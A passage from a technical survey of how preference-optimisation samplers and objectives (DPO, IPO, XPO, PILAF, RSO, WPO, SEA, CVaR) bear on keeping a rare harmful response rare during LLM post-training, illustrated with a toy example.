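where θ* is the optimum and A(θ) is the covariance matrix of the features under the current policy. The correction in any direction is therefore proportional to how much the features vary in that direction. A feature that only C has, with a value of 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, has a variance of 0.001 under the toy reference policy. A feature that only B has would have a variance of 0.089, so the gradient would correct an error in it about 90 times as strongly.

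*Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) proves linear convergence for another method, reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness, when the features have *full affine span*, the stricter condition on differences. The proof also needs a positive lower bound on a matrix of features throughout training, and that bound depends on the starting policy. Such a condition can hold even when a response has a tiny probability, but the guaranteed rate may then be very slow.

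For DPO, Kim and colleagues analyse rounds of training instead of single gradient steps. In each round, the learner draws a new batch from the current policy and fully minimises the DPO loss on it. Each round multiplies the error by a constant factor below one, and a large enough batch can make that factor as small as desired. But the batch must exceed a threshold that grows with the coverage constant, so rarer behaviour raises the minimum batch size.

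Kim and colleagues also give a concrete way to choose an informative set of responses. They draw half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution called a *preferential G-optimal design*. In the statistics of experiments, a G-optimal design is a choice of measurements that keeps the largest prediction error small. They adapt this idea to comparisons between responses and prove that two rounds are then enough, whatever the coverage of the starting policy.

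Such a design could include C however rarely the model writes it. But the learner must know the features of every possible response before training and solve a separate optimisation problem for every prompt. Kim and colleagues leave open whether extra structure in the features could ease these requirements. The first requirement is hard to meet for harmful behaviour, because the developers would need to know in advance how the network represents a harmful response they have not seen.

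*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats tabular policies as log-linear policies in which each response has its own feature. The DPO loss is strongly convex for log-linear policies, so it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum that gradient descent can approach steadily. The loss is not convex in general for broader classes of policies, including neural networks, so these guarantees about speed no longer apply.

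### Choosing the pairs with the largest error

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, also study the tabular setting, but with a sampler that picks the pair with the largest implicit-reward error at each step. They prove that this sampler needs fewer than half as many steps as uniform sampling to shrink the overall error by any given factor, when each uses its best learning rate. This is a constant-factor saving, whereas Shi and colleagues prove a change from linear to quadratic convergence.

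In the toy example, this rule would start with A and C, the pair with the largest error, no matter how rarely the model gives C. That makes it attractive for rare harm, but finding the largest error requires checking every pair against its true reward difference. The ideal sampler is therefore no more practical than uniform sampling over all responses.

The practical version scores pairs that already exist. A reward model estimates how much better one response is than the other, and the score is the size of that difference minus the size of the implicit-reward difference. Huang, Wu and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs with the highest scores, about 24,000, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on them, mainly with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't use a reference policy. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised AlpacaEval 2 results by 2.5 points for Llama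 and 6.2 for Gemma, and Arena-Hard results by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Both benchmarks test general instruction-following, so these gains do not show that the method reduces harm. The method also cannot select harmful responses that were never sampled.

The practical score can also reject the most important pairs. It compares the sizes of the two differences and ignores their signs, to protect against mistakes by the reward model. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model favoured the correct answer by 5.5. Subtracting the signed differences would have given this pair a score of 11.7, nearly seven times the average for that method. Ignoring the signs reduced the score to 0.7, below the practical score's average of about 1.3.

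That protection backfires when the error is in the language model. Suppose the policy overestimates the reward of C by 3.2, as in the earlier example of poor coverage. The true difference between A and C is 1, but the implicit difference is −2.2, so the policy strongly favours the harmful answer. The ideal sampler would choose this pair first because its error is 3.2. The practical score is 1 − 2.2 = −1.2, which is lower than the score of a pair that the policy has already learned perfectly, so the selection would probably discard this pair.

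## Sampling from the model as it trains, round after round

Developers can easily draw pairs from the model they are training, though they can't draw them uniformly from all possible responses. If training mistakenly makes a response more likely, that response appears in more of the new pairs, whereas a fixed dataset stays the same. Suppose a first round of training on the toy example mistakenly raises the probability of the harmful answer C to 7.5%, the worst case that an average squared error of 0.01 permitted. A dataset of 10,000 pairs from the reference policy still contains only about 20 pairs with C. A new batch of 10,000 pairs from the faulty policy contains about 1,440, and their labels leave little doubt that C is worse than the refusal A.

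### Coverage that improves with each round

Kim and colleagues turn this observation into a theory they call the *coverage improvement principle*. Their learner fits each round's batch of n pairs separately, and the penalty always uses the original reference policy. They call the scheme on-policy, although the policy that supplies the pairs stays fixed within a round.

Let r be the distance between the current parameters and the optimal ones, and let C(r) be the worst coverage of the optimal policy π* by any policy within that distance. With high probability, the distance after the next round satisfies

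r_next² ≤ a × C(r) / (λβ²n),

where a depends on the number of features, the size of the rewards and a logarithm of n. The constant λ measures how much the features vary under π*. As r shrinks, C(r) falls towards 1, so every improvement tightens the limit on the next round's error. If the batch is large enough for the first round to bring the policy closer, the later rounds bring it closer still, until the random error of a single batch stops further progress.

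The proof assumes that the policy is log-linear in known features and can represent π* exactly, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Coverage must also worsen fairly smoothly with distance from the optimum.

Under these assumptions, an offline learner, which has only pairs from the reference policy, needs on the order of C/ε² pairs to bring the parameters within ε of the optimum, where C is the coverage constant at the starting distance R. An iterative learner, which samples new pairs each round, needs about C × log(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger. This number still grows as 1/ε² when ε is very small, but the coverage constant no longer multiplies that term. With C = 1,000, R = 4 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the offline learner needs 100,000 pairs and the iterative learner about 3,700. At ε = 0.01, the figures are 10 million and 160,000.

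Kim and colleagues also find that early batches must be large because coverage is poor, and that the last must be large because the learner needs precision. If coverage worsens quickly enough with distance, the batches in between can be much smaller, so the total number of samples is only slightly more than the first and last rounds use.

The separation between the two learners comes from a worst case in which the best policy spreads its probability almost evenly, while the reference policy strongly favours one response. The other responses are rare but wanted, so training makes them more common and the next batch contains more of them. C, a rare harmful response, is quite different because it is unwanted. Successful training makes it rarer, so the next batch contains less of it.

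### Tests on summaries and chat

Kim and colleagues compared a model that draws new pairs in each round with one that makes several passes over the pairs from the first round. On TL;DR summaries, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model kept improving, on average across five runs, over five rounds of fresh pairs. The model that reused the first batch stopped improving early and declined after its first pass.

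For general chat, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a reward model as the labeller. The scores are percentages, and AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects its win rate for response length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 31.97 | 52.46 |
| Three passes over the first batch | 41.26 | 57.16 |
| Fresh pairs, after round 1 | 39.83 | 53.62 |
| Fresh pairs, after round 2 | 43.16 | 54.87 |
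| Fresh pairs, after round 3 | 45.44 | 55.54 |

Training on fresh pairs each round gave a better chat model, although reusing the first batch did better on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. But three rounds of fresh sampling also provide three times as many distinct labelled pairs, so some of the advantage may come from having more data. Drawing all three batches from the original model would separate the effect of more data from the effect of sampling from the updated model. None of these tests measured harmful responses.

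### A feature that only C has

The condition on λ is the weak point of the theory for rare harm. Kim and colleagues require the variance of the features under π* to be at least λ in every direction. If the network has a feature that equals 1 for C and 0 for everything else, that feature's variance under π* is about 0.00014, the probability of C at the optimum. λ can't be larger than that, so 1/λ is at least about 7,000, and the minimum batch size grows in proportion to 1/λ.

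The theorem requires more pairs in each round when the ideal policy, π*, gives C less often. With β = 0.1 instead of 0.5, π* gives C about once in 20 million responses, and 1/λ rises to 20 million.

With the proof's constants included, the theorem needs about a billion pairs per round to guarantee anything about the toy example, even with perfect coverage. Such constants are usually far too cautious, but the dependence on 1/λ has a real cause. The proof bounds the error in every parameter, and only pairs that contain C provide information about a parameter that only C uses.

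Shared features again make the problem much easier. In the single-feature version of the toy example, the variance under π* is 0.0095, nearly 70 times as large, and the theory predicts fast improvement for C too.

Kim and colleagues' two-round method draws half of each batch from a fixed distribution, the preferential G-optimal design, which removes the condition on λ. If every response in the toy example has its own feature, this distribution draws A, B and C a third of the time each. A batch of 10,000 pairs would then include C in roughly 3,000 pairs instead of 20. They prove that about dR²/ε² pairs per round are enough, where d is the number of features.

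Their final guarantee weights errors by how much each feature varies under π*, so an error on C hardly counts towards it. The design protects against that error separately by limiting the uncertainty for every response, so a small average error on the pairs it supplies also means a small error on C. As before, the learner needs the features of C in advance.

### Looking for responses the model almost never gives

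On-policy sampling can't correct a wrong estimate of a response that the model never samples. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, analyse a case with two possible responses and a reference policy that almost never gives the better one. They prove that for any β below about 0.087, there is such a reference policy for which online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best possible value of the objective for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, with one pair per round. That is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. Iterative and offline DPO can fail in the same way.

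Their remedy, XPO, adds an *exploration bonus* to the DPO loss. Each pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. The loss becomes

DPO loss + c × (sum of log π(ỹ|x) over the reference responses ỹ),

where c sets the strength of the bonus. Because training minimises the loss, the new term rewards a policy for making typical reference responses less likely. The policy therefore moves towards responses that might be good and that the labels have not yet ruled out. If they prove to be good, the policy has improved, and if they prove to be bad, the new labels count against them. Researchers call this strategy *optimism*.

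The number of pairs that XPO needs depends on *coverability*, which is the coverage provided by the best possible sampling distribution rather than by the reference policy. In the toy example, a uniform distribution covers every policy with a constant of 3, while the reference policy requires a constant of 1,000.

Xie and colleagues designed the bonus to find good responses, but it would also affect C, the harmful answer. If no pair has contained C, the DPO term fixes only the ratio of A's probability to B's, so the bonus alone determines the probability of C. Minimising the loss exactly would make C as likely as the limits on the policy allow. The model would then give C in the next round, and most labels would favour the other response. XPO could therefore learn that C is bad only after making the model produce it.

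Ordinary gradient training might never get that far. In a tabular policy, the average gradient of the bonus is exactly zero when the policy equals the reference, so the first step doesn't push towards C. The bonus also makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues have no guarantee that training finds the minimum their theorem requires. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) argues that existing bonuses can fail to direct the policy towards under-explored responses under a KL penalty, and proposes a replacement.

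The evidence from real models is thin. After three rounds with a version of Llama-3-8B, XPO scored 29.35 on AlpacaEval 2 against 27.33 for iterative DPO, and 27.2 on Arena-Hard against 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that changing only the random seed can shift such win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either difference. The gap was clearer in school mathematics, where XPO scored 75.97 on GSM8K against 72.93 for iterative DPO.

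*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* shows that exploration can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs, but not the number of responses it must generate. In the paper's hardest case, one good response is hidden among many, and the learner can find it only by drawing responses from the model or by searching an enormous space of parameters. With rewards between 0 and 1 and enough features, the number of draws grows at least in proportion to the smaller of the coverage constant of π* and e^(1/(2β)). The paper also proves that no method that explores only through a sequence of trained policies, as XPO does, can always both use few labels and finish in a reasonable time.

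Its own method, SpannerSampling, uses more computation for sampling instead. It draws many pairs from the reference policy but collects labels only when the two responses differ in a way that earlier labelled pairs don't cover. The number of labels in this phase stays bounded however many responses the method draws. A second phase samples from a policy that ignores reward estimates in directions where the labels leave too much uncertainty.

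These theorems concern responses that the wanted policy gives more often than the reference does. In the toy example that is only A, so the theorems don't require the learner to find C. The labelling rule could still help with C. If C had its own feature, the method would select nearly every pair containing it for labelling until it had collected enough labels, while skipping thousands of comparisons between ordinary refusals. Developers would still have to draw enough responses for C to appear, but they would pay for few labels. In a real network, they would also need a measure of novelty that distinguished C from other responses.

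### When the sampler changes the optimum

All these guarantees assume that each response has a single true reward. Chen and colleagues drop that assumption, mainly by studying identity preference optimisation (IPO). IPO replaces the reward of a response with its *win rate*, the average probability that labellers prefer it to an opponent drawn from the sampler. Writing w(y) for the win rate, and converting their notation to the β used here, the optimum is

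π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/β).

Changing the sampler changes which opponents each response is compared with, and this changes the optimum. The effect is tiny in the toy example. With β = 0.5, C has a probability of about 0.00064 after IPO training, whether the opponents come from the reference policy or from a uniform distribution.

Larger effects appear when preferences don't fit a single scale. Suppose labellers are irritated by refusals, so they prefer A to B, and A to C, only 55% of the time. But they prefer B to C 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent these preferences. The table gives the implicit reward of each response relative to A at the optimum for IPO or DPO.

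| Response | IPO, reference sampler | IPO, uniform sampler | DPO, reference sampler | DPO, uniform sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, vague answer | −0.05 | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.44 |
| C, harmful answer | −0.09 | −0.20 | −0.38 | −0.89 |

With the reference sampler, the opponent is usually a refusal, so the strong preference for B over C has little effect. The refusal ranks first, with C not far behind. With the uniform sampler, a third of the opponents are harmful answers. This pushes C down more than twice as far, but it also raises B above the refusal, because B is so strongly preferred to C. Each result is the exact optimum for its sampler, so neither is a training error.

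Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampler protects IPO from such reversals. Even when a majority prefers one response to each of the others, IPO with a uniform reference policy may give a different response the highest probability. For any such set of preferences, some sampler gives the majority's favourite the highest probability, but choosing that sampler requires knowing the preferences.

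Reversals can't happen if preferences are *strongly transitive*, meaning that labellers prefer a response over a much worse one at least as strongly as over one in between. Chen and colleagues find that, for such preferences, sampling higher-ranked responses more often can widen the gaps between them. Their theorem requires a condition that tends to hold among the leading responses but can fail for poor ones. In the original toy example, IPO's gap between A and B is 4% wider under the reference sampler than under a uniform one, but the gap between B and C is 7% narrower. Sampling what the model usually writes widens the gaps between common responses, but it can narrow the gap that matters for harm.

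### Oscillation and collapse

When the policy chooses its own opponents and then trains against them, these effects can build up over many rounds. Chen and colleagues describe the process with two settings. The on-policy share m (λ in their paper) is the fraction of responses that come from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. The second setting, α, controls how far the reference policy follows the current one. Each round computes

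π_next(y) ∝ π(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α) exp(w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the win rate against the current mixture of opponents. When α = 0, the original model remains the reference. When α = 1, each round starts with the previous round's policy as its reference.

Preferences can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Labellers who judge different pairs by different standards might prefer a refusal to a vague answer, the vague answer to a harmful one, and the harmful one to the refusal. Suppose that each response wins its favourable comparison with probability ½ + a, and that the fixed source and the original reference are both uniform. The balanced policy, which gives each response one third, is then unstable if

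α² + a²m²/(3β²) > 1.

With 70% preferences (a = 0.2), fully on-policy sampling and a fixed reference, this happens when β is below about 0.115. At β = 0.1, a policy that starts with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% soon swings so that each response ranges between roughly 10% and 60%, peaking about every four rounds. A developer who tested the model after one round might find the harmful response uncommon, but two rounds later it could be the most common response.

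Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy from any starting point:

α + (m/2β) × ‖P − ½‖ < 1.

Here P is the table of preference probabilities, and the norm measures how far the preferences are from indifference. In the rock-paper-scissors example at β = 0.1, drawing half of the responses from the fixed source lowers the left side to 0.87, so the oscillation stops.

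If preferences are strongly transitive, the policy can undergo *entropy collapse*, putting nearly all its probability on one response. With α = 1, each round adds to the advantage gained in earlier rounds, and the policy converges to only the top-ranked response. Some variety remains when α is below 1, but it shrinks as α approaches 1.

The moving reference seems to matter more here than on-policy sampling. In the original toy example with β = 0.5 and fully on-policy IPO, C settles at about 1 in 1,600 if the reference is fixed and at about 1 in 90,000 if α = 0.9. Replacing the on-policy opponents with uniform ones barely changes either figure. The bound on collapse that Chen and colleagues prove for α below 1 contains the factor m(1 − m), so it gives no information about fully on-policy sampling.

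Collapse onto a refusal would make the model safer on this prompt, even if its answers became less varied, but collapse onto the wrong response would be disastrous. Kim and colleagues describe the same mechanism in REBEL, a method that fits implicit rewards to a reward model's scores and uses the previous policy as its reference. After k exact rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(kr/β), as if β had been divided by k. With correct rewards and β = 0.5, five rounds reduce the probability of C to about 1 in 20 million. But if the reward model mistakenly gives C a score of 2, the probability of C is 0.8% after one round and 96% after five.

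In the chat experiments by Kim and colleagues, REBEL's AlpacaEval score rose to 43.81 in the third round and fell to 42.90 by the fifth. A corrected version, which subtracts the implicit reward already learned, reached 44.07 in the fifth. REBEL's decline fits the theory, but it is smaller than the variation between random seeds that Xie and colleagues report for similar benchmarks.

A fixed reference partly protects against labels that favour C. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so with α = 0, IPO can't change the odds of C against another response by more than a factor of e^(1/β), or 7.4 at β = 0.5. With α = 0.9, the limit over many rounds is e^(1/(β(1−α))), or about 485 million.

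Chen and colleagues ran these dynamics on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses on several attributes. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, they picked one attribute at random and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. This produced 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They ran each setting for 3,000 rounds, starting from a uniform policy. On the cyclic tables, the average size of the oscillations grew with α and with m/β. On the strongly transitive tables, raising α or m/β led the final policy to put nearly all its probability on a single response.

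The runs show that the predicted behaviour also occurs outside specially constructed examples. But choosing an attribute at random for each pair makes cycles more likely than using a consistent standard would, yet only about 2% of the tables were cyclic. The experiments also updated the probabilities of four responses directly instead of training a language model, and none of those responses was rare at the start.

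### Evidence about C as it grows rarer

The analysis by Chen and colleagues assumes that every preference probability is known, even for responses the policy hardly ever gives. In practice, a learner must estimate these probabilities from labels. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues studied what happens to a rare harmful response when the probabilities are estimated, but simple counting suggests an answer.

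The table assumes that the learner fits each batch of 10,000 on-policy pairs separately and that C has its own parameter. The last column gives the factor by which a typical error in the labels would multiply or divide the odds of C when β = 0.5.

| Probability of C when the batch is drawn | Expected pairs containing C | Typical error in the odds of C |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 1,444 | 1.1 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 2.7 times |
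| 1 in 6,900 (the optimum) | 2.9 | 14 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | No pairs with C in 82% of batches |

On-policy sampling should therefore be good at correcting a harmful response that has become common, but poor at keeping a rare one rare. At the optimum, a batch contains about three pairs with C. With three such pairs, there is a 2% chance that labellers favour C in all of them, and training on that batch would then raise C's probability. The next batch would contain more examples of C, and their labels would push the probability down again. This feedback prevents C from staying common, but it can't hold the probability much below the level at which C appears about once per batch. For 20,000 responses per round, that level is about 1 in 20,000, which would still mean 50,000 harmful answers in a billion responses to this prompt.

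Keeping the pairs from earlier rounds would reduce the problem, because the learner would still have the labels it collected when C was more common. The version of online DPO that Xie and colleagues analyse keeps these pairs, but Kim and colleagues' procedure fits only the newest batch.

Drawing some responses from a fixed source would also help. XPO takes one response in each pair from the reference policy, so 10,000 pairs would include about 10 reference responses that were C, no matter how rare C had become in the trained policy. But if the reference policy gave C only once in a million responses, 10,000 pairs would usually include none.

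## Weighting the sampler towards a posterior distribution

For practical training, Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution in their fast samplers with a *posterior*, by which they mean a distribution over responses chosen to lie close to the optimal policy π* or to the policy in training, π_θ. This differs from the term's meaning in Bayesian statistics, where a posterior is a distribution updated on evidence.

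They choose π_θ raised to the power 2β and renormalised, which is much flatter than π_θ when β is small. In the toy example with β = 0.1, this distribution would produce the harmful answer C 13.5% of the time. But they then sample at a temperature of 2β, which raises each probability to the power 1/(2β) and cancels the flattening. Part of their practical sampler therefore draws from π_θ itself, which produces C 0.1% of the time.

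### The performance difference lemma

The reason for staying close to these two policies is a result that Shi and colleagues call the performance difference lemma. If r̂(y) is the implicit reward of π_θ, the objective J(π_θ) is the average of r(y′) − r̂(y′) over responses y′ from π_θ.

For the optimal policy, the true reward minus its own implicit reward is the same for every response, and equals J(π*). Using the implicit reward of π_θ instead adds β log[π*(y)/π_θ(y)]. The average of r(y) − r̂(y) over responses y from π* is therefore J(π*) + β KL(π*‖π_θ). Subtracting the first average from the second gives

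J(π*) − J(π_θ) = (average of δ(y,y′), with y from π* and y′ from π_θ) − β KL(π*‖π_θ).

The KL divergence is never negative, so the value lost is at most the average of δ. The coverage guarantee for DPO relies on this inequality.

At the start of training in the toy example, with β = 0.5, the average of δ is 0.031 and the KL term is 0.013, so the actual loss is 0.018. Pairs containing C contribute only 0.0008 to the average.

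If a sampler draws one response from π* and the other from π_θ, the training pairs match those in the lemma and the coverage constant is 1. Shi and colleagues conclude that a sampler should favour pairs with a high joint probability π*(y)π_θ(y′). Since π* is usually unavailable, they use π_θ for both.

### Rejecting samples to approach the optimum

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, try to sample from π* itself. Their method, RSO, first trains a reward model on existing human preferences. It then draws candidates from the reference policy and accepts each with probability

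exp((r(y) − r_max)/β),

where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. The accepted responses follow the optimal policy for the fitted reward, and the constant Z(x) again cancels. A very large β accepts everything, while a β near zero accepts only the best candidate.

When the rewards are correct, RSO rejects worse responses more often. With β = 0.5, the rule always accepts the refusal A, accepts the vague answer B 37% of the time and accepts C 14% of the time. About 3 of 10,000 pairs would then contain C, compared with 20 under the reference policy.

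In the experiments, RSO drew 64 candidates per prompt, kept 8, and used the reward model to label pairs of them. The table shows results for a 770-million-parameter T5 model trained with the DPO loss on TL;DR summaries and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. The judge, a version of PaLM 2, compared each model's responses with reference texts. Human raters chose the best of the three models' responses.

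| Source of pairs | TL;DR, judge's win rate | TL;DR, chosen by raters | Dialogue, judge's win rate | Dialogue, chosen by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human-labelled pairs | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Reference policy | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| RSO | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of rejection, since the reward model labelled the pairs in both. Rejection added 1.4 to 2.8 points by the judge's scores and much more by the raters'. Most of the gain in the judge's scores for dialogue came from using the model's own responses with reward-model labels.

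Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that pairs must be drawn from π* to estimate π* properly. This claim is stronger than the theory supports, because under ideal conditions the choice of sampler does not change the optimum.

### Reweighting pairs that already exist

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reweights stored pairs instead of sampling new responses. It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by w(y_w)w(y_l), where w(y) is the probability of the response under the current policy. This is meant to imitate on-policy sampling. If the policy generated pairs endlessly and kept only those in the dataset, each stored pair would appear in proportion to this product.

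The raw probabilities of long responses are tiny and vary enormously, so Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They also divide each token's probability by the expected probability of a token sampled at that position, so that responses typical of the policy get weights near 1.

The geometric mean greatly shrinks the gap between rare and common responses. If two responses of 100 tokens differ in probability by a factor of 1,000, their geometric means differ by only 7%. So a stored harmful response that the policy rarely gives can keep most of its weight, even though true on-policy sampling would almost never produce it. But WPO cannot add a harmful response that the dataset lacks.

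With UltraFeedback pairs written by other models, WPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% under DPO to 24.4% for a Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-Instruct. Weighting each pair only by the probability of its rejected response worked about as well as the full method, while weighting it only by the probability of its preferred response did worse than plain DPO in most settings. This is some evidence that training should concentrate on the bad responses a model is likely to give, but Zhou and colleagues note that their data has no safety component.

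*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that WPO does not correctly adjust for off-policy data, although WPO consistently improved on DPO in the paper's experiments. Importance sampling would also divide by the probability of each response under the model that wrote it. Without that division, responses that the original model wrote frequently still have too much influence.

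### Matching the gradient of the true objective

A DPO step moves the model in a direction that reduces the loss on preference pairs, which isn't necessarily the best direction for increasing J. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) choose the sampler so that the two directions agree. Half the time, both responses come from π_θ. Otherwise, one comes from a distribution proportional to π_θ exp(r̂) and the other from one proportional to π_θ exp(−r̂).

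The exact version of this scheme weights each pair by π_θ(y)π_θ(y′)/σ′(h), up to a constant for each prompt, where h is the implicit-reward difference. Dividing by the slope σ′ corrects for the curvature of the sigmoid, as in the mixed samplers of Shi and colleagues, so each pair contributes roughly π_θ(y)π_θ(y′)δ(y,y′). Feng and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient points in the direction that increases J fastest, apart from a term of order δ².

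Agreement with J also means giving little weight to rare responses, as J does. For a tabular policy, the derivative of J with respect to the parameter for C is proportional to π_θ(C). At the start of the toy example, this derivative is −0.00095, compared with −0.045 for the vague answer. Every implicit reward is zero at that point, so PILAF is identical to ordinary on-policy sampling, and both would put C in about 20 of 10,000 pairs.

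Feng and colleagues also calculate that the information from one comparison is proportional to σ(z)σ(−z), where z is the true reward difference, multiplied by the square of the difference between the responses' features. The first factor is 0.25 when labellers have no preference and about 0.01 when they agree 99% of the time. If the features differ equally, comparing two responses with similar rewards therefore gives about 25 times as much information as comparing a response with an obviously bad one. Efficient labelling may then include few comparisons that involve flagrant harm.

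*PILAF: Optimal Human Preference Sampling for Reward Modeling* tested its sampling method, PILAF, by training Llama-3.1-8B on the HH-RLHF dataset, which covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, with a reward model as labeller. After the second round of iterative DPO, PILAF had an average reward of −9.80 and a KL divergence of 25.0 from the reference model, compared with −10.16 and 35.2 for on-policy sampling. It reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. When new pairs were drawn at every step, PILAF and on-policy sampling had nearly equal rewards, at −4.88 and −4.96, but PILAF's divergence was 15.4 instead of 21.5. Generating pairs with PILAF takes about 1.5 times as much computation as on-policy sampling. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, and an average score cannot show whether harmful responses became rarer.

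### A Bayesian posterior over rewards

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, use a posterior in the Bayesian sense, a distribution over reward functions given all the labels so far. It narrows as labels accumulate. Their algorithm uses *Thompson sampling*, which draws one reward function at random from the posterior and picks the response that this function ranks highest. It therefore picks a response with an uncertain reward in proportion to the probability that the response is the best.

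The algorithm chooses the second response according to who provides the labels. If users provide them, it repeats the procedure it used to choose the first response, because both responses should be good. If paid annotators provide them, it picks the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain, measured by the variance of the predicted preference across the posterior.

Computing an exact posterior is infeasible for a large model, so the practical version, SEA, trains several small reward networks on top of a frozen language model and uses their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. It searches only among candidates sampled from the current policy.

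The variance rule could find C more often than the other three methods. Suppose SEA drew 20 candidates per prompt and always chose C as the second response when C was among them. About 200 of 10,000 pairs would then contain C, ten times as many as under on-policy sampling. Once the networks all gave C similarly low scores, the variance would fall and SEA would select C less often. But networks that had never been trained on C might also give it similar scores by chance, and SEA can't select C when it isn't among the candidates.

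Liu, Chen and colleagues tested SEA on TL;DR summaries with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. SEA needed a half to a fifth as many labels as ordinary online DPO to reach the same win rates. Picking pairs only for their uncertainty gave the worst responses during training, but a better final policy than the procedure designed for users. The rule for paid annotators, which seeks both high reward and uncertainty, gave the best final policy.

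### When one response costs far more than the rest

Whether a sampler that follows the lemma can neglect a rare response depends on how bad that response is. Suppose C has a probability of 10⁻⁵ under both the reference and the current policy. If its reward is 0, pairs containing C contribute about 0.00001 to the average of δ, out of a total of 0.030, and the sampler can safely neglect them, at least as far as J is concerned. If the reward is −1,000, they contribute 0.01, a quarter of the new total.

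The lemma is true in both cases, since its derivation doesn't limit the rewards, but the advice does not always follow from it. A pair contributes its joint probability multiplied by δ, and Shi and colleagues base the sampler on the joint probability alone. That is reasonable if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, because δ then starts no larger than 1. But with a reward of −1,000, δ for A and C starts at 1,001.

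Importance sampling estimates an average most precisely when it draws each item in proportion to its probability times the size of its contribution. By that rule, 13% of pairs should contain C, compared with 1 in 100,000 when the sampler uses the joint probability alone.

However, preference labels can't supply the reward of −1,000. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference measures how consistently labellers prefer one response, not how much damage the other would do. If labellers choose the harmful answer over the refusal once in 10,000 comparisons, the implied difference is only 9.2. With that difference, giving the harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁵ lowers the expected reward by about 0.0001. No feasible number of labels could establish a difference of 1,000.

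The training signal saturates in the same way. At the start of training, the gap between actual and predicted preferences for C against A is −0.23 if their rewards differ by 1, and −0.5 if they differ by 1,001. Making the harm a thousand times worse only roughly doubles the training signal against C each time it appears. The guarantee for PILAF is also weaker here, because the error term of order δ² is no longer small.

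One advantage of severity is that labellers would almost never mistake such a response for the better one. The policy also does not have to learn the full difference. With β = 0.5, an implicit-reward difference of 10 is enough to divide the odds of C against the refusal by nearly 500 million. It is harder to get C into a pair in the first place.

### Objectives that count the worst responses

Risk-sensitive training changes the objective so that bad outcomes count for more. A common choice is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that limits on average harm are inadequate because very safe responses can offset harmful ones. They apply CVaR to the reward minus the KL penalty, using the formula

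CVaR_α(G) = max over η of [η − (1/α) × average of max(η − G, 0)],

where G is the penalised reward of a response. The threshold η marks where the worst fraction begins, and the objective multiplies any shortfall below it by 1/α.

The table shows how much each objective falls in the toy example when a probability of 10⁻⁵ moves from the vague answer to C, starting from a policy equal to the reference.

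| Reward of C | Ordinary average | Worst 1% | Worst 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000005 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| −10 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10.5 |
| −1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1,000.5 |

CVaR can therefore make a rare response matter even when the reward scale understates its harm, but only if α is about as small as the response's probability. If α is much larger, most of the worst fraction consists of vague answers.

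The approach has two other limits. Liu, Wu and colleagues take the worst fraction of responses separately for each prompt and then average over prompts, so harm confined to a very rare prompt still gets little weight. They also sample responses from the policy itself. A batch of 64 responses to one prompt has a 0.06% chance of including C, and a batch without C contains no direct evidence against it.

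Their main contribution is a single model that takes α as an input, so users can choose how cautious it should be without retraining. They report that it performs about as well as separate models trained for each risk level, in tests on two Pythia models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) presents an earlier method that trains for one fixed risk level, and which avoided harmful outputs better than standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) adds risk aversion to DPO by applying a risk measure at every step of a response, which is more conservative than applying it once to the whole response.

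Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, change the sampler as well as the loss. They note that CVaR methods tend to need many samples, and that penalising bad responses more heavily usually lowers average performance. Their method, RePULSe, combines ordinary reinforcement learning with a second loss that lowers the probability of responses drawn from a distribution proportional to

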